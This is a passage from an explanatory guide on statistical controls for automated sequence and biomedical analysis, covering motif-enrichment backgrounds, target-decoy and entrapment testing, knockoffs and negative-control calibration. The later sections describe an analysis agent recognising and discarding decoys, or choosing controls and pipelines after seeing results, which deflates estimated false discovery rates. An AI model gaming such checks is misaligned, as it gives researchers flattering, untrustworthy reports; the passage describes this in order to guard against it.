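They recommend checking for the problem by plotting each motif's enrichment score against its GC content. If the background is good, most motifs score near zero and a few stand out. A bad background produces a trend across all the motifs, with scores rising towards the GC-rich or GC-poor ones, whichever the foreground's composition favours. A list of the top ten motifs hides this trend because it shows only the highest scores. The plot needs no extra data, and an agent can fit a line through the points and test its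 slope.

### Ways to build a background

The simplest fix is to shuffle the letters of each foreground sequence. The shuffled sequence has exactly the same length and GC content, so the SP1 example above would no longer produce a false motif. But in real DNA, each letter depends partly on the one before it, and shuffling single letters destroys that dependence.

The most important of these concerns CpG, a C followed by a G on the same strand. Vertebrate cells attach methyl groups to DNA mainly at CpGs, and a methylated C easily mutates into a T, so most CpGs have disappeared over evolution. The human genome is about 41% G and C, so CpG should make up about 4% of neighbouring pairs by chance, but it makes up only about 1%. A single-letter shuffle of ordinary human DNA puts the missing CpGs back. GGGCGG contains a CpG, so the shuffled background has perhaps four times as many copies of it as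 real DNA, which could hide a real threefold enrichment.

A dinucleotide shuffle avoids this by rearranging the sequence at random while keeping the count of every neighbouring pair. For instance, it could turn ACGATCA into ATCGACA, since both contain the pairs AC, CG, GA, AT, TC and CA once each. Both have the same letters and a single CpG, but the shuffle may break up any motif longer than two letters.

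*BiasAway* (Khan, Riudavets Puig and colleagues, 2020) extends this shuffling to words of any length k, where k = 1 is the single-letter shuffle and k = 2 the dinucleotide shuffle. It can also shuffle within a sliding window, by default 100 bases wide and moving 50 bases at a time, which helps when composition varies along the sequence. For example, a peak may be GC-rich in the middle and ordinary at the edges. Shuffling its full length would spread the extra Gs and Cs evenly, so GC-rich motifs would look enriched at the centre.

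Another approach is to generate new sequences from a Markov model, which draws each letter with probabilities that depend on the letters just before it. A third-order model uses the previous three letters. It reproduces the frequencies of short words on average, whereas a shuffle reproduces them exactly.

BiasAway can also take real DNA from elsewhere in the genome. It sorts a pool of genomic sequences into 1%-wide bins by GC content, then picks a random sequence from the matching bin for each foreground sequence. A second version also compares how GC content varies along each sequence, using the same sliding window.

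| Background | What it preserves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random genomic sequences | Repeats and other real structure | The foreground's GC content |
| Single-letter shuffle | Length and letter counts | CpG and other pairs, all larger structure |
| Dinucleotide shuffle | Length, letters and neighbouring pairs | Repeats, real binding sites, local variation |
| Dinucleotide shuffle in windows | The same, and roughly where along the sequence they occur | Repeats, real binding sites |
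| GC-matched genomic sequences | GC content and real structure | CpG frequency, local variation |
| GC-matched in windows | GC content along the sequence, real structure | CpG frequency |

The CpG entries in the last two rows are easy to overlook, but two sequences can both be 65% G and C while one has several times as many CpGs. This happens when one comes from a CpG island, an unmethylated stretch of DNA near a gene. If genomic background sequences were matched to such a foreground by GC content alone, the foreground would show a spurious excess of GGGCGG. Khan and colleagues added plots and statistics that compare the two sets in GC content, pairs of neighbouring bases and length, which an agent can check before it looks at any motifs.

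Longer sequences are more likely to contain a given motif by chance. At 50% G and C, about 11% of 500-base sequences contain GGGCGG on a given strand, compared with about 22% of 1,000-base sequences. An agent that compares peaks of varying width with a background of fixed width can therefore find false enrichment for nearly every motif at once.

### Ten backgrounds on 43 datasets

Worsley Hunt and colleagues compared ten backgrounds on 43 human ChIP-seq datasets, using 166 position weight matrices. The backgrounds were random genomic sequences, HOMER's matched sequences, a random draw from accessible DNA, four kinds of shuffle, a third-order Markov model and two kinds of GC matching. Nobody knows every protein that acts in a real set of peaks, so they judged each background by whether its results were plausible. Most of the 166 scores should be near zero and show no trend with GC content,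 and the motif of the protein that the antibody targeted should be among the few high scores. That motif is in effect a positive control, and most of the others are negative controls.

Using random genomic sequences as the background biased the scores towards GC-rich motifs in some datasets. Shuffling single letters or dinucleotides removed this bias. Dinucleotide shuffles did better than single-letter ones, with scores closer to zero and the right motif in the top five for more than 60% of the datasets. The Markov model did as well as the dinucleotide shuffles on the other measures but was worse at finding the right motif. GC-matched genomic sequences did best overall. BiasAway's version and HOMER's were about equal on most measures, but BiasAway's put the right motif in the top five more often, by 11 percentage points.

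The comparison has two weaknesses. The group that built BiasAway designed and scored it, and its assumption that most motifs should score near zero is only roughly right. Transcription factors work in groups, so a partner's motif may be truly enriched, and a background that wiped out every partner would look good on that measure. The ranking of the targeted protein guards against this to some extent, since a background that removed all signal would do badly on it. The gap between random and GC-matched sequences is hard to doubt because it is also expected from the arithmetic, but the 11-point gap between two GC-matched backgrounds is less certain.

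An analysis can fail to find the right motif even when the background is well chosen. Worsley Hunt and colleagues estimated that, on average, only 61% of peaks contain the standard motif of the targeted protein. The others may reflect indirect binding through another protein, an imprecise antibody or the tendency of DNA to break at promoters.

### When shuffled DNA is too easy to beat

Shuffled sequences match the composition of the foreground but lack genomic structure such as repeats. Human DNA contains more than a million copies of one repeat, called Alu, each about 300 bases long. Suppose 100 of 1,000 foreground sequences contain a copy with the same 10-letter word in it. Among shuffled sequences of 500 bases, with the four letters in roughly equal proportions, fewer than one in 1,000 would contain that word. The software would therefore report at least a hundredfold enrichment for a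 motif that is there only because it is part of the repeat. GC-matched genomic sequences contain repeats too, so they make a fairer comparison if the analyst treats repeats the same way in both sets.

Promoters have their own structure, including binding sites that many genes share. If an agent compares the promoters of 300 genes that respond to a drug with shuffled copies of the same sequences, it will find motifs that are common in promoters generally. The finding may be true, but it isn't evidence about the drug's effects. Promoters of genes that don't respond to the drug would be a better background. Fulcher and colleagues faced the same choice with brain maps, where the two null models tested different hypotheses.

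Some experiments also select DNA fragments that all share a short sequence. *Differential DNA Methylation Analysis without a Reference Genome* (Klughammer, Datlinger and colleagues, 2015) compared methylation between types of blood cell in humans, cows and carp. Its method uses an enzyme that cuts DNA at CCGG, so comparing the fragments with ordinary genomic DNA would show an excess of CCGG regardless of any difference between the cells. GC-rich and CpG-rich motifs were also more common in fragments that were more methylated in granulocytes than in lymphocytes (both are white blood cells), and the study corrected for this with random sequences of the same base composition.

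The correction seems to have worked better for one group of results than for the other. Among the fragments with more methylation in lymphocytes, four motifs were enriched in all three species. Three of these belong to proteins well known for controlling the development of the cell family that includes granulocytes, which makes them a decent positive control. The fragments with less methylation in lymphocytes gave 29 motifs, none of them shared by all three species. Four were shared by two species, and three of those belong to KLF1, KLF5 and EGR2, which bind GC-rich DNA. A leftover composition bias would produce much the same result. Fragments from the same experiment with no difference in methylation would have been a stricter background than random sequences, because they were also treated with the enzyme.

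### When the background removes the signal

Matching the background too closely can hide a real motif. In the extreme case, the shuffle preserves the counts of words as long as the motif. If an agent sets k, the preserved word length, to 6 and tests GGGCGG, every shuffled sequence contains exactly as many copies as the original, so the enrichment is 1 whatever the motif's biological role. Preserving long words can also leave the sequence unchanged. A 200-base sequence contains 195 overlapping six-letter words, and because 4,096 such words are possible, most of those present occur only once. Often they can be joined in only one order, which reproduces the original sequence.

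Genomic backgrounds can also mask a real motif in subtler ways. If the pool includes regions where the same protein binds, perhaps because they fell just below the threshold for a peak, the background contains the motif too. DNA next to a real site can contain extra copies of it. Motifs also affect a sequence's composition, especially when the sequence is short, so matching composition exactly may remove part of the difference being tested. The same thing happens in ecology when a null model preserves totals that competition has shaped.

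Correctly matching the background's GC content also reduces sensitivity. Suppose a protein really binds GGGCGG, and 10% of 1,000 foreground sequences contain a copy in addition to any that occur by chance. If both sets have 50% G and C, the pattern appears in 11% of background sequences and 20% of foreground sequences, and the p-value is about 3 in 100 million. If both have 65%, the shares are 44% and 50%, because nearly half of the sequences would contain the pattern by chance anyway. The p-value is then about 0.006, well above the 0.0003 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for 166 motifs. Chance copies really are more common in GC-rich DNA, so this loss of sensitivity does not mean that the background is over-matched. An agent that switched to a GC-poor background to "recover" the motif would get an artificially low p-value.

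Checking where a motif falls within the peak gives some protection against both errors. The targeted protein's motif tends to cluster around the point where the most sequenced pieces overlap, as Worsley Hunt and colleagues confirmed in about 340 datasets. The outer parts of the same regions, 250 to 500 bases from that point, can therefore serve as a background from the same neighbourhood of the genome. GC content can also rise towards the centre, so the agent should check that unrelated motifs of similar composition don't cluster there too.

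### Smell genes and the Ikaros motif

Mice have about 1,150 working genes for olfactory receptors, the proteins that detect smells, and each nerve cell in the nose uses just one of them. Young, Luche and Trask (2011), in *Rigorous and thorough bioinformatic analyses of olfactory receptor promoters*, searched for motifs that might help explain how. They started with 432 genes whose starting points they could locate, and kept 314 after removing recent duplicates, because copies of one ancestral promoter share motifs by descent, so they are not independent evidence. They treated the 200 bases before each gene's start as its promoter.

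The study used two negative controls: the 200 bases before each promoter, and 10,000 sets of promoters shuffled so that the counts of each base and each neighbouring pair stayed the same. It also tested whether the motif matches had changed less during evolution than the bases around them, as working binding sites often do. After a Bonferroni correction, a motif family needed a p-value below 0.000282, so 1,000 shuffled sets would have been too few, because the smallest p-value they can give is about 0.001.

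| Motif family | Matches in the promoters | Matches in the preceding 200 bases | Average matches in shuffled promoters |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E | 167 | 24 | 27.4 |
| TATA box | 391 | 494 | 311 |
| Ikaros | 123 | 69 | 65.6 |

O/E proteins, which were already known to matter in these cells, passed the controls easily. The TATA box, a common AT-rich motif near the start of genes, gave contradictory results. None of the 10,000 shuffled sets had as many matches as the real promoters, but the neighbouring DNA had more. An agent that ran only one control would have reported either a clear enrichment or none, depending on which it chose.

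Young and colleagues plotted where the matches were and found a sharp peak between 60 and 10 bases before the start of the gene, where a working TATA box should be. GC content rises in the rest of the 200 bases, which makes AT-rich matches rarer there and cancels out the peak in the total. Comparing that total with the neighbouring DNA therefore missed the peak. The promoters of rats, humans, dogs and cows showed the same pattern. Young and colleagues concluded that at least some of these genes use a TATA box, although earlier work had mostly classed them as lacking one.

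Loosening the threshold for a match raised the number of TATA matches from 391 to 2,388, or more than seven per 200-base promoter. Most of those must be chance matches. The looser threshold was useful for the longer and more specific O/E motif, where it found 653 matches, most of them conserved between species, compared with 198 in the preceding DNA.

An extra control changed the conclusion about Ikaros, a family of transcription factors. Its motif passed all three tests, and other researchers had already noted Ikaros sites in some of these promoters. But the Ikaros motif contains GGGA, which reads TCCC on the opposite strand, and TCCC is the core of the O/E motif, so real O/E sites were probably producing the Ikaros matches. Young and colleagues masked the O/E and TATA sites in the promoters and in both controls, then repeated the analysis. Ikaros no longer passed all three tests.

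No choice of background sequences could have exposed that mistake, because a real motif was enriched but the software misnamed it. Masking shows that the enrichment gave no separate evidence for Ikaros proteins, although they might still bind there by competing for the same sites.

Eight families still passed all three tests after masking and correction, and they were 1.4 to 1.6 times as frequent in the promoters as in the preceding DNA. All eight belong to homeodomain proteins, a large group with similar AT-rich motifs that includes two known regulators of smell genes, Lhx2 and Emx2. Young and colleagues reported no new common motif. The DNA around these promoters is 36.4% G and C, against about 42% for the mouse genome, so a six-letter motif made only of As and Ts would be about 1.7 times as frequent there by chance. A comparison with random genomic sequences could therefore have shown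 an enrichment at least as large as the true one, even if no protein bound the motifs.

### A checklist for an agent

The numerical limits below are rules of thumb, and the analyst should fix them before seeing any motif results.

1. Write the claim as a comparison: "more frequent in A than in B". If the claim is about promoters that respond to a drug, B is promoters that don't. If B is "the genome", ask whether anyone would care about the answer.
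2. Cut all sequences to one length, centred on the peak's highest point (201 bases is a reasonable default). Merge overlapping peaks and keep one copy of each recent duplicate. Mask repeats in both sets or in neither.
3. Build two backgrounds: real sequences of type B with the foreground's GC content, and a dinucleotide shuffle of the foreground. In BiasAway these are `biasaway g` and `biasaway k` with k = 2. Remove the foreground regions, and any weaker peaks for the same protein, from the genomic pool.
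4. Compare the sets before scanning. Rebuild a background if its mean GC content differs from the foreground's by more than one percentage point, or its CpG frequency by more than a tenth. If GC content varies along the sequences, use the windowed versions, `biasaway c` and `biasaway w`.
5. Scan all the sets with the same motif library, score thresholds, letter frequencies and strands. Save the complete output, including motifs that show nothing.
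6. For each motif, report the share of sequences with a match in the foreground and in each background, the ratio, and a p-value corrected for every motif in the library. If the p-values come from shuffles, check that the smallest possible one is below the corrected threshold.
7. Plot enrichment against the GC content of the motifs and fit a line. If the slope differs clearly from zero, discard the results and go back to the third step.
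8. Run a negative control on the whole pipeline. Draw 100 fake foregrounds from type B sequences without the protein, each with the real foreground's length, GC content and CpG frequency, and repeat steps 3 to 7 on each. If more than ten of the 100 yield any "significant" motif, the procedure is unsound at the 5% level.
9. Run a positive control. Plant a known motif in 10% of the sequences of a fake foreground and check that the pipeline finds it. In a ChIP-seq study, also check where the targeted protein's own motif ranks. If the planted motif fails, report that the analysis could not have detected an effect of that size.
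10. Mask the strongest motif in the foreground and the backgrounds, then test again. If other motifs disappear, report them as one finding with several possible proteins, and check which of those proteins the cells actually make.
11. Report a motif as enriched only if it passes against both backgrounds. If they disagree, plot the positions of the matches and state which comparison supports the claim. Adding scrambled versions of the motifs to the library gives a separate count of how many false ones get through.

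## Decoys: counting false discoveries with items known to be false

Besides choosing a suitable background to compare each motif with, an analyst can add scrambled motifs to the library of real candidates as decoys, which are items known to be false. If the analysis accepts some decoys, it is probably also accepting unlabelled false candidates, and the number of accepted decoys gives a rough estimate of how many. The method comes from proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, where researchers have also learned much about how it fails.

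### How target-decoy search works

To find out which proteins a sample contains, a laboratory cuts them into short chains called peptides. A mass spectrometer breaks up the peptides and records the masses of the fragments as a spectrum. Software then compares each spectrum with what every peptide in a database should produce, and returns the best match. There is always a best match, even if the spectrum is mostly noise or the right peptide isn't in the database. Target-decoy search estimates how many of these matches are wrong:

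1. For each real peptide in the database (a "target"), make a decoy by reversing or shuffling its amino acids. The decoy has the same length and composition but should not exist in the sample.
2. Search each spectrum against the targets and decoys together, and keep only the best match.
3. Sort the matches by score.
4. At each possible cutoff, count the targets and decoys above it. The estimated false discovery rate is (decoys + 1)/targets.
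5. Pick the most lenient cutoff at which the estimate stays within the tolerated rate. Report the targets above it and discard the decoys.

If 10,000 targets and 99 decoys score above a cutoff, the estimate is 100/10,000, or 1%. If lowering the cutoff adds 1,500 targets and 500 decoys, the estimate rises to 600/11,500, or 5.2%, and about a third of the extra targets are probably false.

The count works because an incorrect match should be no more likely to be a target than a decoy. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, state that this must hold whatever the match's score and whatever happens to the other matches. If it does, the procedure provably keeps the false discovery rate within the chosen limit. That rate is an average over many experiments, so the false share in any one list can be higher or lower.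 The count also can't identify which of the 10,000 peptides are false discoveries.

The added 1 keeps the estimate above zero when a list contains no decoys, much as it keeps a permutation p-value above zero. It also sets a minimum length for the list. At a tolerated rate of 1%, the software can't report anything unless at least 100 targets pass. At 5%, the minimum is 20.

An analyst can also use decoys to calculate p-values by comparing each target's score with the scores of all the decoys. Wen and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction and a similar one to p-values calculated this way. In the researchers' tests, both corrections were conservative and yielded substantially fewer peptides than direct competition did.

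### Shuffled motif libraries

A position weight matrix has one column for each position in the motif, so shuffling the columns produces a decoy motif. An agent with a library of 166 matrices can make one decoy for each and run all 332 through the same analysis. If 60 real motifs and 15 decoys pass, the estimated false discovery rate is (15 + 1)/60, or 27%, with the standard correction of adding one to the decoy count.

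That estimate stands even if all 60 motifs have corrected p-values below 0.001. The p-values assume that the foreground and background sequences are exchangeable, while the decoy estimate assumes only that false motifs and decoys pass equally often. In the earlier example, GGGCGG looked enriched only because the foreground had more Gs and Cs than the background. A decoy such as GGGGCG would pass just as easily, exposing the mismatch. The agent should then fix the background. Raising the cutoff until 30 real motifs and two decoys remain would lower the estimate to 10% but leave the bias in place.

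When the list of findings is short, the estimated false discovery rate can't go very low. Young and colleagues ended up with eight motif families in their study of smell genes, and with one decoy per motif, the lowest possible estimate for eight findings is 1/8, or 12.5%. Using more decoys per motif lowers this limit. If each motif has to outscore ten decoys of its own, a false motif is ten times as likely to lose as to win, so the agent can divide the decoy count (with its added 1) by ten, and the lowest possible estimate falls to 1.25%. Motif libraries also contain many near-copies, so 15 passing decoys may reflect only two or three independent accidents, which makes the estimate less stable than it would be with 15 independent ones.

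Shuffling the columns preserves the motif's length, its GC content and how strict each column is. It also preserves the distribution of scores in random DNA, provided that each letter is independent of its neighbours. *Efficient and accurate P-value computation for Position Weight Matrices* gives a short proof. For every sequence that gets a certain score from the real matrix, rearranging its letters in the same way as the columns gives an equally probable sequence with the same score from the decoy. In such DNA, a given score threshold therefore produces chance matches at the same rate for both matrices.

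Real DNA violates that assumption. GGGCGG contains a CpG, the pair that is rare in vertebrate genomes, but one of its shuffles, GGGGGC, does not. That decoy could be about four times as common as the real motif in human DNA without any biological reason. Shuffling can also break a motif's symmetry. TTCCNGGAA, the core of the motif for the STAT family of proteins (N can be any letter), reads the same on both strands. A shuffled version usually doesn't, so it has two chances to match at each place in the genome, while the real motif has only one.

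Matching a motif's composition evidently doesn't ensure that the decoy is equally common in real DNA. *Prediction and Experimental Validation of Novel STAT3 Target Genes* made 100 shuffled versions of the STAT motifs and kept the 42 whose number of matches in a reference dataset was within 15% of the real motif's. Of those, it used the ten least like the original.

Daily, Patel and colleagues (2011), in *MotifMap*, built several such safeguards into a genome-wide map of binding sites. For each matrix, their software shuffled the columns up to 10,000 times to get up to ten decoys. It rejected decoys too similar to the original and, for mammals, required them to have the same CpG frequency as the original. The analysis excluded matrices shorter than eight letters or with fewer than three acceptable decoys. The software then counted sites in the genome, whereas the other examples here count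 motifs. For each motif, it divided the median number of sites matched by the decoys by the number matched by the real matrix, counting only sites with the same or better scores for match quality and conservation between species.

A 10% limit on the estimated false discovery rate kept 519,108 of about 2.55 million candidate sites in one version of the human genome. It kept 1,577 of 115,387 in yeast and 69 of 88,895 in the worm, for which there were only six matrices. There was very little evidence that the other matches in the worm genome, nearly all of them, were binding sites.

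Shuffling a matrix's columns can't produce a useful decoy for a repetitive motif. If every column favours G, the decoy is the same as the original and passes whenever the original does, so a real effect looks false. *mRNA Levels in Control Rat Liver Display Strain-Specific, Hereditary, and AHR-Dependent Components* warns about this bias. That study ran five tests on 123 matrices: one with shuffled matrices, two with shuffled sequences and two with different sets of real promoters. It reported only motifs that passed at least four tests, so a repetitive motif could fail the matrix test and still be reported.

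Decoys can also provide a separate baseline for each motif. In *Identification and characterization of constrained non-exonic bases*, a motif's enrichment is the share of its matched bases that fall in the regions of interest, divided by the same share for its control motifs. If 6% of the motif's matched bases and 4% of the controls' matched bases fall there, the enrichment is 1.5. A bias towards GC-rich regions would raise both shares and mostly cancel out. *Inference of transcriptional regulation using gene expression data* instead shuffled each of its matrices 1,000 times to get a p-value, then corrected for the 15 comparisons.

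None of these methods would have caught the mistake with Ikaros in the study of smell genes. The Ikaros motif seemed enriched because it overlaps the O/E motif, and most scrambled versions of it would lack that overlap. Decoys have the same limitation in proteomics. Wen and colleagues note that shuffled peptides can't account for errors in which the software confuses a peptide with a closely related one that is in the sample.

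### Entrapment: testing the decoy method

Many proteomics programs re-rank their matches using machine learning trained on the same targets and decoys. If the labels leak into the ranking, decoys move down the ranking while false targets stay where they are, so the estimated false discovery rate falls without any drop in the true rate.

Entrapment tests for this by adding a second set of false items that the program treats as ordinary targets. A tester adds, say, one shuffled peptide for every real one and records which are which. The program makes its own decoys for the enlarged database and reports its findings at a claimed false discovery rate of 1%. The tester then counts the entrapment peptides among those findings.

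Suppose the program reports 9,920 original peptides and 80 entrapment peptides. The entrapment peptides alone make up 0.8% of the 10,000 reported. But if the program accepted 80 false peptides from the entrapment half of the database, it probably accepted about 80 from the original half too, which would make the false discovery rate 1.6%. The 0.8% is therefore a lower bound on the rate, and the 1.6% is an estimated upper bound. A lower bound above the claimed 1% would show that the program fails, while an upper bound below 1% would show that it works. Here 1% lies between the two bounds, so the test is inconclusive.

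In general, suppose a search makes T original and E entrapment discoveries, and the database has r entrapment items for each original one. The lower bound is then E/(T + E), and the upper bound is E(1 + 1/r)/(T + E). Wen and colleagues found that only three of 17 published entrapment studies had used a method that could support a claim of good error control. Several had used the lower bound as proof that a program worked. *ProjDIA*, a 2026 paper on a new search method, avoids this confusion by reporting the raw entrapment rate and the corrected estimate separately.

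The upper bound is often too high, so Wen and colleagues devised a tighter one that pairs each entrapment peptide with the original it was shuffled from. The ordinary upper bound counts every reported entrapment peptide twice. The paired version counts a reported entrapment peptide once if its original scored higher, twice if the original missed the cutoff, and three times if the original passed with a lower score. They checked the method on a known mixture of 18 proteins, adding 636 castor-bean peptides to the database for every peptide from the mixture. Any castor-bean match had to be false, so they could measure the error directly, and the paired estimate was close to the measured value.

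They then tested software for two kinds of experiment. In the older kind, the machine picks out peptides one at a time to break up. Four established programs for such data seemed to keep close to their stated rates. In the newer kind, called data-independent acquisition, the machine breaks up everything within a range of masses together, so each spectrum mixes fragments from many peptides. Wen and colleagues ran three programs for this kind of data at a claimed 1% rate, two of them on ten datasets and EncyclopeDIA on four. They checked the lists of peptides and of proteins separately:

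| Program | Peptide lists: valid / inconclusive / invalid | Protein lists: valid / inconclusive / invalid |
|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | 1 / 8 / 1 | 0 / 3 / 7 |
| Spectronaut | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 10 |
| EncyclopeDIA | 1 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 4 |

EncyclopeDIA had the worst protein result, with an error rate between 6.7% and 9.1% on one human dataset. A single-cell dataset was the hardest for DIA-NN and Spectronaut, with peptide error rates between 2.3% and 4.7% for DIA-NN and between 3.8% and 7.6% for Spectronaut. DIA-NN reported 48.3% more peptides in that dataset than it would have at an estimated error rate of 1%.

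One objection is that testing shuffled decoys with shuffled entrapment peptides is circular, because both could share the same flaw. Wen and colleagues accept that this has some merit. But the lower bound requires only that the entrapment peptides be absent from the sample, and most of the findings of failure are based on it. Peptides from another species, the usual alternative, also have problems. In one widely used dataset, the species chosen for entrapment was also a possible source of contamination, so a "false" match might have been real.

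These failures also distort the choice of software. When researchers compare programs by the number of proteins found at a 1% false discovery rate, a program that actually exceeds that rate has an unfair advantage. An agent that tries several pipelines and keeps the one with the most findings will tend to choose one with poor error control. To guard against this, whoever sets up the agent could add scrambled motifs to its library under ordinary-looking names, let it make its own decoys, and count how many of the planted motifs it reports.

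### Knockoffs for correlated variables

A shuffled decoy is too easy to beat when the candidates are correlated. In a study of blood pressure with many blood markers, marker A might affect blood pressure, while marker B has no effect but rises and falls with A. Shuffling B's values among the patients breaks its link with A and therefore with blood pressure. The real B then easily beats its shuffled copy, and the analyst wrongly reports that B affects blood pressure.

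*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) replaces the shuffle with an artificial copy called a knockoff. B's knockoff has the same correlation with A, and with every other marker, as B does. The analyst constructs it without looking at blood pressure, so it adds no information about blood pressure to what the markers already carry. The analyst then fits a model to all the markers and knockoffs together and scores how strongly each one predicts blood pressure. If B has no effect of its own, it is no more likely to outscore its knockoff than to be outscored by it. The analyst counts a marker win when a marker outscores its knockoff by a wide margin, and a knockoff win when the knockoff outscores the marker by the same margin. In the stricter version of the method, the estimated false discovery rate is (knockoff wins + 1)/marker wins, which is the same as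 the target-decoy formula.

Knockoffs require stronger exchangeability than a simple shuffle does. Swapping any set of ineffective markers with their knockoffs must leave all correlations among markers and knockoffs unchanged. Each knockoff should also differ from its original as much as that condition allows, or neither will score clearly higher than the other. If markers A and B are nearly identical, their knockoffs will be too, and the method may miss both markers.

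The proof covers linear models with at least as many observations as variables. That excludes a typical genetic dataset with 20,000 genes and 100 patients. Later versions drop this limit but need a good model of how the variables are jointly distributed. An agent that gets this model wrong will produce unfair knockoffs.

### Negative-control outcomes in health records

In health records, analysts can use real drugs and unrelated real illnesses as decoys instead of inventing them. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* cites a comparison of two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, that used ingrown nails as a negative-control outcome because neither drug should affect them.

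In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) kept the outcome fixed and varied the drug, because prescriptions are easier to identify in records than illnesses are. They repeated published studies of two suspected side effects, liver injury from isoniazid (a tuberculosis drug) and stomach or upper-gut bleeding from sertraline (an antidepressant). They then ran the same analyses on drugs that were not linked to the outcome in product labels, a reference book on drug-induced disease, or the research literature. They had enough data for 34 such drugs for liver injury and 46 for bleeding.

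About 5% of the control drugs should have reached significance by chance, but 17 of 34 did for liver injury and 33 of 46 did for bleeding. All 33 appeared to increase bleeding. A second study design for bleeding, which compared each patient with the same patient at other times, also gave 33 of 46, although not the same 33. In the first design, sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2 for bleeding (1 would mean no association), with a p-value below 0.001. This is not strong evidence that sertraline causes bleeding, because many of the harmless drugs had similar or higher odds ratios.

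Empirical calibration uses these false effects to correct the p-value. The ordinary test divides the logarithm of the estimate, y, by its standard error, σ. The calibrated test estimates the average bias among the controls, μ, and its spread, τ, and uses

(y − μ)/√(τ² + σ²)

Sertraline's odds ratio of 2.2 has a logarithm of 0.79, with a standard error of about 0.07. If, for illustration, the controls had an average odds ratio of 1.5 (a logarithm of 0.41) and a spread of 0.3, the calibrated statistic would be 0.38/0.31, or about 1.2, and the p-value about 0.21. Even an infinitely large study would have a p-value of about 0.20, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias.

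Calibration brought the share of significant controls down to about 5%. Schuemie and colleagues also applied it to effect estimates from the medical literature and concluded that at least 54% of findings with p-values below 0.05 would no longer be significant. That figure is less certain than the counts for the control drugs, because it assumes that other studies were biased in similar ways to those the team replicated. Some studies show little bias on their negative controls. In *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis*, 91% to 96% of the 95% confidence intervals for negative controls included "no effect", depending on the database, and calibration barely changed the p-values.

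The method assumes that the drug under study is biased in much the same way as the controls (the exchangeability condition). The controls for bleeding included ferrous gluconate, an iron supplement. Doctors prescribe it for anaemia, which bleeding can cause, so it will appear associated with bleeding for a reason that may not apply to an antidepressant. Controls can also turn out to have real effects, which widen the spread of their estimates and make the calibrated test too cautious. Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, works on making calibration more robust to such partly valid controls. An agent could produce almost any result by picking its controls after seeing their estimates, so it should fix the list beforehand.

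*Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (Schuemie, Hripcsak and Ryan, 2018) added positive controls with planted effects to calibrate confidence intervals as well as p-values. After calibration, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time.

### When decoys are easy to recognize

The clearest case of decoys that failed comes from drug discovery. Chemists use software to predict which small molecules will bind to a protein, and many have tested this software on a collection called DUD-E, which covers 102 proteins and contains 22,886 molecules known to bind to them and over a million decoys. The decoys resemble the real binders in simple physical properties but differ in structure, which is meant to make them unlikely to bind.

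In *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on DUD-E using the three-dimensional structure of each molecule in the protein's binding site. The networks' average AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen binder outranks a randomly chosen decoy, was 0.98, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When Chen and colleagues replaced the protein with a single dummy atom and trained new networks, the average was still 0.98. When they trained networks with the protein and removed it only for testing, the scores changed by an average of 0.0006. The networks were meant to learn how molecules fit proteins but were hardly using the protein.

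This is partly because molecules that bind to the same protein often look alike. But networks also did well on proteins unrelated to the ones they had trained on. A network trained on molecules for an HIV enzyme scored 0.998 on those for COMT, a human enzyme with a different function and no significant sequence similarity. Chen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned what DUD-E's decoys look like.

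To test this, they built a new set in which the decoys for each protein were known binders of the other 101 proteins. For pairs of proteins with different functions, the average score fell from 0.618 to 0.500, the score expected from guessing. For networks tested on the protein they had trained on, the average fell only from 0.983 to 0.927, because the binders still resembled each other.

Better decoys are hard to make because they must resemble the real items without being real themselves. *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* used a neural network to design decoys that match the binders' physical properties more closely. Their average structural similarity to the binders was 0.26, against 0.25 for DUD-E's own decoys, so the closer match didn't seem to increase the risk that some decoys really bind. A generator can introduce its own patterns, so the test with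 the protein removed is still worth running on any new set. Daily and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they rejected scrambled motifs that were too close to the original.

### Keeping the labels away from the agent

If decoys have names like `SP1_shuffled_03`, an agent can identify them without learning subtle chemical patterns. It can then delete them or lower their scores, which reduces the estimated false discovery rate without improving the analysis. With 60 real motifs and 15 decoys, removing 12 of the decoys cuts the estimate from 27% to 7% and leaves the same 60 motifs in the report.

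This can happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose 15 of the 60 motifs are false, and the agent sensibly drops every motif whose protein the cells don't make. That removes 20 motifs from the real library, five of them false. It also removes all 15 decoys, because no cell makes a protein for a scrambled motif. The estimate is now 1/40, or 2.5%, although ten of the remaining 40 motifs (25%) are false. Each decoy should therefore keep the name and annotations of the motif it came from, so that the filter treats both alike. The filter would then remove about five decoys and leave ten, giving an estimate of 11/40, or 28%.

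Replacing the names with random codes helps, but an agent may still recognize the contents. It can look up a matrix in a public database and find that no such motif exists, or guess without a label that ingrown nails are a decoy in a study of blood thinners. *DART-Eval*, a benchmark for language models trained on DNA, tests this kind of recognition by inserting the motifs of 1,443 transcription factors into neutral sequences and checking whether a model can tell them from shuffled versions. This skill is useful in a model of gene regulation, but if an agent uses it to discard decoys, the decoy count can no longer be used to estimate false discoveries.

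Separate code should therefore hold the labels, apply the agent's finished scoring rule to every item and count the results. Once the agent has fixed its settings, this code should also draw fresh decoys to check whether the agent has fitted its filter to the original ones by adjusting it until few passed. Hidden entrapment items give a further check, as hidden null datasets do for a whole analysis. If the estimated false discovery rate is 2% using the agent's own decoys but 25% using the entrapment items, the agent has learned to remove decoys without getting better at avoiding false findings.

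## Forking paths: accounting for every analysis the agent tried

Decoys and permutation tests check an analysis whose settings are already fixed. An agent usually chooses those settings after looking at the data, which raises the chance of a false finding even if the agent then runs only one test.

Most people understand p-hacking as running many tests and reporting the best one. In a 2013 paper on what they called the garden of forking paths, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out that honest researchers who run a single test can have the same problem. This happens when they choose the test after seeing the data and would have chosen a different, equally sensible one if the data had looked different. A p-value describes how often chance would produce a result this extreme in other datasets, so it has to allow for the tests the researchers would have run on those datasets.

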